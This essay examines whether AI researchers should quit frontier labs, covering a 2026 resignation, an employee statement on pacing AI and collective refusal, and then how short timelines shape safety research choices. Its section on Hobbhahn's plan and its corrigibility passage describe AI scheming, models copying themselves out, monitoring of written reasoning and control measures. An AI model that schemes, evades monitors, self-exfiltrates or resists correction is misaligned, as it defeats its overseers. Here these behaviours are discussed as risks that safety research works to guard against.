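Biology offers better evidence, because researchers can study what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies unexpectedly. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 such deaths and found a lasting 5 to 8 percent drop in the quality-adjusted number of papers the scientists' collaborators published. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, looked at whole fields and found that collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field while outsiders published more. The outsiders'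 papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

So others did fill the gap, but with different research. This counts against the simplest version of the replacement argument, in which someone else does the same work. But an AI company can fill a vacancy faster than a scientific field can, and it can have the new person follow the existing plan. A junior engineer on a large team is probably easy to replace, while the few people who set a laboratory's direction are not.

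The argument for staying also depends on the kind of work a researcher does. One who tests models for dangerous abilities may add very little risk herself, so if she left, the company might lose her caution without becoming any safer. The argument is much stronger for her than for somebody who makes models more capable and occasionally objects at meetings.

The Next Web describes researchers who carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. People often confuse this argument with one about companies. Competition gives a company a reason to continue, but it gives a researcher hardly any reason to stay, because a single resignation doesn't stop the company. The employees of several companies also can't all be right that theirs is the most responsible one.

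A researcher's next move can matter as much as her decision to leave. Jan Leike took his safety research from OpenAI to Anthropic. A researcher who leaves one frontier company to build models for another may not slow anyone down. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and he left publicly in the hope that others would reconsider.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, but only the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and that people who built AI expressed more fear in private than to the press. He hoped that companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require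 a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Hubinger wrote in answer that Coxon was right, and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everybody within ten years at more than 10 percent. His answer is good evidence that the private fear Coxon described was real. The figure is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and many researchers would give a far lower one. But Hubinger's case shows that someone can share Coxon's view of the danger and still decide to stay.

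Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly is harder to assess. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which people could use to justify going faster. His is one of the few accounts from inside a frontier company of how a perceived race affects argument among staff, though four months is a short time to observe it.

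His departure is harder to dismiss as publicity because he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, and by November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, he had pledged to donate his equity. The sacrifice is evidence of his sincerity, but he could still be mistaken about the danger.

By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios, though one person can account for several views. Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and argues that the difference this time was the size of the audience. In a BBC interview that weekend, reported in The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon said that people still at the company were frightened too.

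Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the idea. Babel correctly presents the essay as coming after Coxon's departure, but Amodei had already signed a similar request in July, so Coxon can't have given him the idea. Coxon may still have affected the essay's timing or reception.

### What 1,100 employees asked for

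The July request, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the number later reached 1,171.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the world may need the option to buy time, but it doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. A researcher who thought that a pause in 2026 would be a mistake could have signed it without contradiction. The statement doesn't say what should trigger a slowdown or how long one should last. It asks nothing of the companies, and the signatories don't promise to do anything themselves. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, goes further than the statement does, saying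 that the signatories urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

That probably helped to attract so many names, including people with a lot to lose from a slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their support makes the request harder for officials to ignore, but it also makes the statement a poor test of dissent, because an engineer at Anthropic took little risk by signing a document that her chief executive had signed.

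John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, said he signed because the statement helped to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This can matter a lot when people will act only if others do. Suppose each of ten researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous project if at least seven of the others did. If each believes she is the only one with doubts, all ten will do the work. Once they learn of one another's doubts and conditions, all ten can refuse, although nobody's opinion of the project has changed.

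The statement *Pacing the Frontier* showed researchers that many of their colleagues wanted a way to slow down, but not who would refuse an assignment or how many others would have to refuse first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on it that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatures don't show whether he and his colleagues would stop together.

### From signing to refusing

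AI employees have put effective collective pressure on their company at least once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the value of their shares was at risk. An employee who refuses to train a model for safety reasons lacks that support and those incentives.

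A 2018 campaign at Google is closer to the case in question, because staff opposed something managers wanted. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. The victory was limited, since the Pentagon could hire other companies. By April 2026, Google's staff were again protesting about military work.

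Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that this kind of pressure works because companies fear that their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. He says it has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. The Maven case partly supports him, but campaigns that achieve nothing are easier to forget, so the record may look better than it is.

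Astral Codex Ten proposes that researchers form unions or less formal councils, and reports that the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already helps those interested. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, which could include the size of safety teams or protection for whistleblowers. Staff who went on strike over a purely technical danger would lose that protection, but a company would still be reluctant to dismiss dozens of researchers it could hardly replace.

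The proposal also gives researchers a response when managers cite a competitor. If OpenAI's managers said that they had to build a riskier kind of model because Anthropic otherwise would, OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's whether they would refuse too. Astral Codex Ten argues that such an agreement between employees would attract less attention from competition authorities than one between the companies. No group of AI researchers has yet tested this, and an agreement between employees of two American companies would leave out everybody else. The people who build the most capable models would also need to take part, because if only the safety researchers stopped work, the company would continue with less checking.

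Researchers who want to bargain in this way have to give up the belief that somebody else would take their place, because a company that could easily replace them would have no reason to negotiate. The best researchers are probably hard to replace at present. But the companies are trying to automate AI research, and a walkout would do much less harm to a company whose AI could continue the work.

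## How short deadlines change AI safety research

The companies' plans to automate AI research also set a deadline for safety researchers. If AI systems take over most research within a few years, a ten-year safety project may finish too late to affect how companies build them. This deadline comes partly from a forecast and partly from competition, which may bring it forward.

Safety researchers who expect powerful AI soon disagree about what to do. Some focus on methods that a company could use within a year or two. Others think rushing like this leaves the central problem unsolved.

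### The case for work that will be ready

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for near-term work in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company. He imagined that such a company had promised to carry out his safety plan if it caused no more than three months' delay, and tried to work out what he would propose.

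He assumed that researchers with only two or three years left would make no major breakthrough and would have to rely on better versions of existing tools, and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. His plan therefore has two minimum goals. The company must keep its model secure, so that nobody can steal it and it cannot copy itself elsewhere. The first AI that greatly speeds up research must also not be successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A company that could trust this AI could use it to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year, before building anything more powerful.

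Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Hobbhahn wanted companies to preserve this, even if it doubled the cost of ordinary use, and to monitor the reasoning closely for signs of scheming. He also wanted much more work on control, which means restricting and checking an AI so that it can do little harm even if it is scheming, in case the written reasoning became unreadable or misleading. He wanted some people to continue fundamental research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), but gave it lower priority because "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

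A short deadline can make slow projects urgent too. Some security measures a company will need when it automates its research take years to develop, so it has to start on them before they seem necessary.

The plan depends heavily on its assumptions. One commenter pointed out that it omits governments. Someone who expected officials to act might spend the same two years demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to them and preparing for emergencies. Hobbhahn wrote that any plan without all of his top priorities would very likely end in catastrophe. When another commenter objected that readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough for the first such AI, he conceded that he meant a risk higher than humanity should accept. This weaker claim still supports the work he recommends, but it gives less reason to postpone everything else.

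### The case that near-term work misses the central problem

Near-term safety tools may stop working when people need them most. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered theoretical work on alignment, made this objection in 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would suddenly become much more general but the training that made it behave well would not carry over. He thought that research plans at the time mostly neglected this problem.

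If Soares is right, a monitor might work on every model up to 2027 and fail on the next one, and tests on the earlier models would give little warning. If abilities grow more gradually, experience with each model helps researchers prepare for the next. Two people can therefore agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about what research to do in the near term.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, criticised the field's choice of problems in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). He compared researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his main example, Alice spends months working on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even if somebody has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She realises she has got nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue opposing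 sides for a judge. He gets small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After many such decisions, the field is full of people like Bob, whether or not debate is useful. Wentworth also thinks many people glance at the hard problem, see nowhere to begin and turn back to an easier one.

He blames this mainly on how the field recruits, and thinks it needs people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD. Short deadlines could strengthen the selection he describes, though he does not blame them. Suppose 50 researchers choose an easy problem and 50 a hard one. After six months, 60 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second have a result. After three years, the figures are 90 and 30 percent. A funder that keeps only people with results will have 30 on the easy problem and two or three on the hard one if it decides after six months, or 45 and 15 if it waits three years.

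Rivalry could also affect which theory of safety a company adopts. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two experts. One believes that alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views allow for some racing, so the executive makes the second expert's theory the company's official position. The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose its safety research this way.

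One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another found his account of people turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought that curious researchers could do great work without attacking the central problem directly. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. His critics have a good answer if Bob's small results add up to a solution, or reduce the danger while others look for one, but it is much harder to tell whether his work will matter than to see that he has published something.

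### Two years or six

A researcher's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive should affect which project she chooses. Suppose project A takes two years and is worth 1, while project B takes six years and is worth 5, but neither is worth anything unless she finishes it before powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrives within two years, both projects fail, so that possibility should not affect her choice.

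Let p be the chance that at least six years remain, given that at least two do. If at least two years remain, A is worth 1 and B is worth 5p on average. She should choose B if

5p > 1, or p > 1/5.

For example, she might put the chance of powerful AI at 20 percent within two years and 75 percent within six. Then p is 25 divided by 80, or about 31 percent, and B is the better choice even though it will probably be late.

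The choice depends not only on the date by which she gives powerful AI even odds of arriving, but also on how confident she is in that date. Suppose two people give even odds that it will arrive within four years. One is confident in that date, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance of having at least two years and a 10 percent chance of having at least six. For her, p is 11 percent and A is better. The other is less sure and puts the two chances at 70 and 35 percent, so p is 50 percent and B is better. *AI in 2025* (2025) reports that prominent commentators roughly agree on a range of 2 to 20 years. For someone who thought every date in that range equally likely, p would be 78 percent.

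The calculation overstates the case for B in one respect, because a researcher who finishes A has four years left for other work. Suppose she could follow it with two more projects of the same length and value, and that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. She should then choose B only if p is above about 41 percent, which means a yearly chance of powerful AI below 20 percent. If she could do only A, B would be the better choice at any yearly chance below 33 percent.

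The value of a project can also depend on when powerful AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much good the work would do in that case, which it calls leverage. Suppose A is worth 3 if powerful AI arrives in two to six years, because few other safety methods will be ready, and 1 if it arrives later. If p is the probability that it arrives later, B has to be worth more than 3(1 − p) + p, which requires p to be above 43 percent. But work might achieve less when time is short, because companies have less time to adopt it. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore can't assume that their work matters most if they are right.

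### Handing unfinished research to AI

Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete line of research could be useful, because people could hand it to AIs as soon as AIs can do research. A human who clarifies a neglected problem gives those AIs another direction to pursue.

Suppose AI researchers have a 10 percent chance of completing B in time if powerful AI arrives after two years but before B is finished. B is then the better choice if p is above 11 percent, rather than 20 percent. If that chance is more than 20 percent, B is better whatever the value of p.

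That chance may depend on near-term work. A company can't rely on safety research by an AI that might be scheming, and the monitors and tests that Hobbhahn wants are meant to rule out scheming. If nobody does project A, handing project B to an AI may achieve nothing. An AI that speeds up safety research can probably also speed up work on more capable models, so the handover may gain less time than it seems to. Wentworth counts the hope that near-term AI will solve the harder problems as one of the excuses people make for avoiding them. The hope may be correct even if people use it as an excuse.

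Handing work over to AI would also change what a researcher should produce. Hobbhahn admits that he has not thought the idea through, but he suggests that people might stop doing most experiments themselves and instead write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out. A precise description of what would count as solving a hard problem could then be worth more than a partial result on an easier one.

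### Many researchers with the same forecast

If each researcher chooses the project that looks best on its own, the field as a whole may make less progress. Suppose two teams both think that p is 15 percent. The first team to work on A adds 1, but a second adds only 0.6 because the two duplicate some work. A team on B adds 0.75 on average. If each team ignores the other, both choose A and together add 1.6, which is less than the 1.75 they would add by splitting up.

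Unlike researchers racing for credit, these teams may care only about safety and still choose the same problem, because both use the same forecast and neither accounts for the other's choice. This crowding should be easier to prevent. The teams could share their plans, or one funder could support both projects.

If nearly everyone relies on the same forecast and prepares for powerful AI in 2028, but it arrives in 2036, the field will have very little long-term work to draw on. It therefore makes sense for some people to do long-term work even if most researchers, deciding individually, would choose short-term work.

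### What safety researchers work on

A yearly survey gives some idea of how researchers divide their time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorted papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 lines of research and estimated how many people worked full-time on many of them. The table gives six examples.

| Line of research | What it tries to do | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
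|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's training until its outputs are acceptable | More than 500 | 18 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 100 or more | 57 |
| Activation engineering | Change a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals | 20–100 | 15 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Build systems that provably meet a safety specification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict rare failures from a mathematical account of a model's workings | 1–10 | 5 |
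| Tiling agents | Ensure that an AI keeps its goals when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |

The estimates of staff numbers suggest that far more people work on improving and testing current models than on theory, though the figures are guesses and the same person can appear under several headings. For six lines of theoretical research, they total 10 to 60 people. *AI in 2025*, the review's editorial, describes iterative alignment as the world's strategy in practice and says everyone admits its methods are individually weak.

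Theory looks much larger when measured by publications instead of people. The review lists about 65 papers and posts on theory and about 180 on evaluating models. The 500 or more people in iterative alignment account for only 18, probably because companies publish little of what their training teams do. Arb Research warns that it mostly finds work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. It will therefore miss some of the early, confused work that critics of the field think is most valuable.

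The review's website also matches lines of research to the problems they might help solve. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 lines of research that might help with specifying human values, but only 6 for corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown. Corrigibility becomes harder as AI gets more capable, so the small number somewhat supports Soares's complaint. But the matches are the reviewers' best guesses, and a line of research can involve one person or hundreds.

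### Whether the mix has changed

The yearly reviews can't show whether near-term work has gained a larger share. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360. Most of the increase to 800 therefore probably comes from a wider search. The reviewers also spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, compared with about one in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). They changed their main categories, and they do not total public funding, which could have been another measure.

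Even so, some changes are visible. Evaluation had grown so large by 2025 that the reviewers gave it its own section. The review also describes a new approach to interpretability, set out in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), that favours simple tools with immediate, measurable uses over a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction and gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal signals into recognisable concepts.

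This looks like the effect of a short deadline, but the team had also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, so researchers with plenty of time might have given them up too. Most of the field had not followed. The 2025 review lists 44 papers and posts on the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, but only 3 on pragmatic interpretability.

Evaluation could have grown for reasons other than shorter timelines. More capable models give testers more to find, and researchers had little written reasoning to study until models routinely produced it. European and Californian rules now require frontier companies to assess serious risks. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for iterative alignment, because customers want models that follow instructions. Even leaders with a firm date in mind may not control what their staff study. Arb Research quotes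 Sam Altman as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

MIRI is a clearer case of a deadline changing research. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Under the argument for near-term work, it would have switched to quicker technical projects instead. But people who doubt that even quick projects will be enough can see a short deadline as a reason to leave technical research and try to postpone the deadline.
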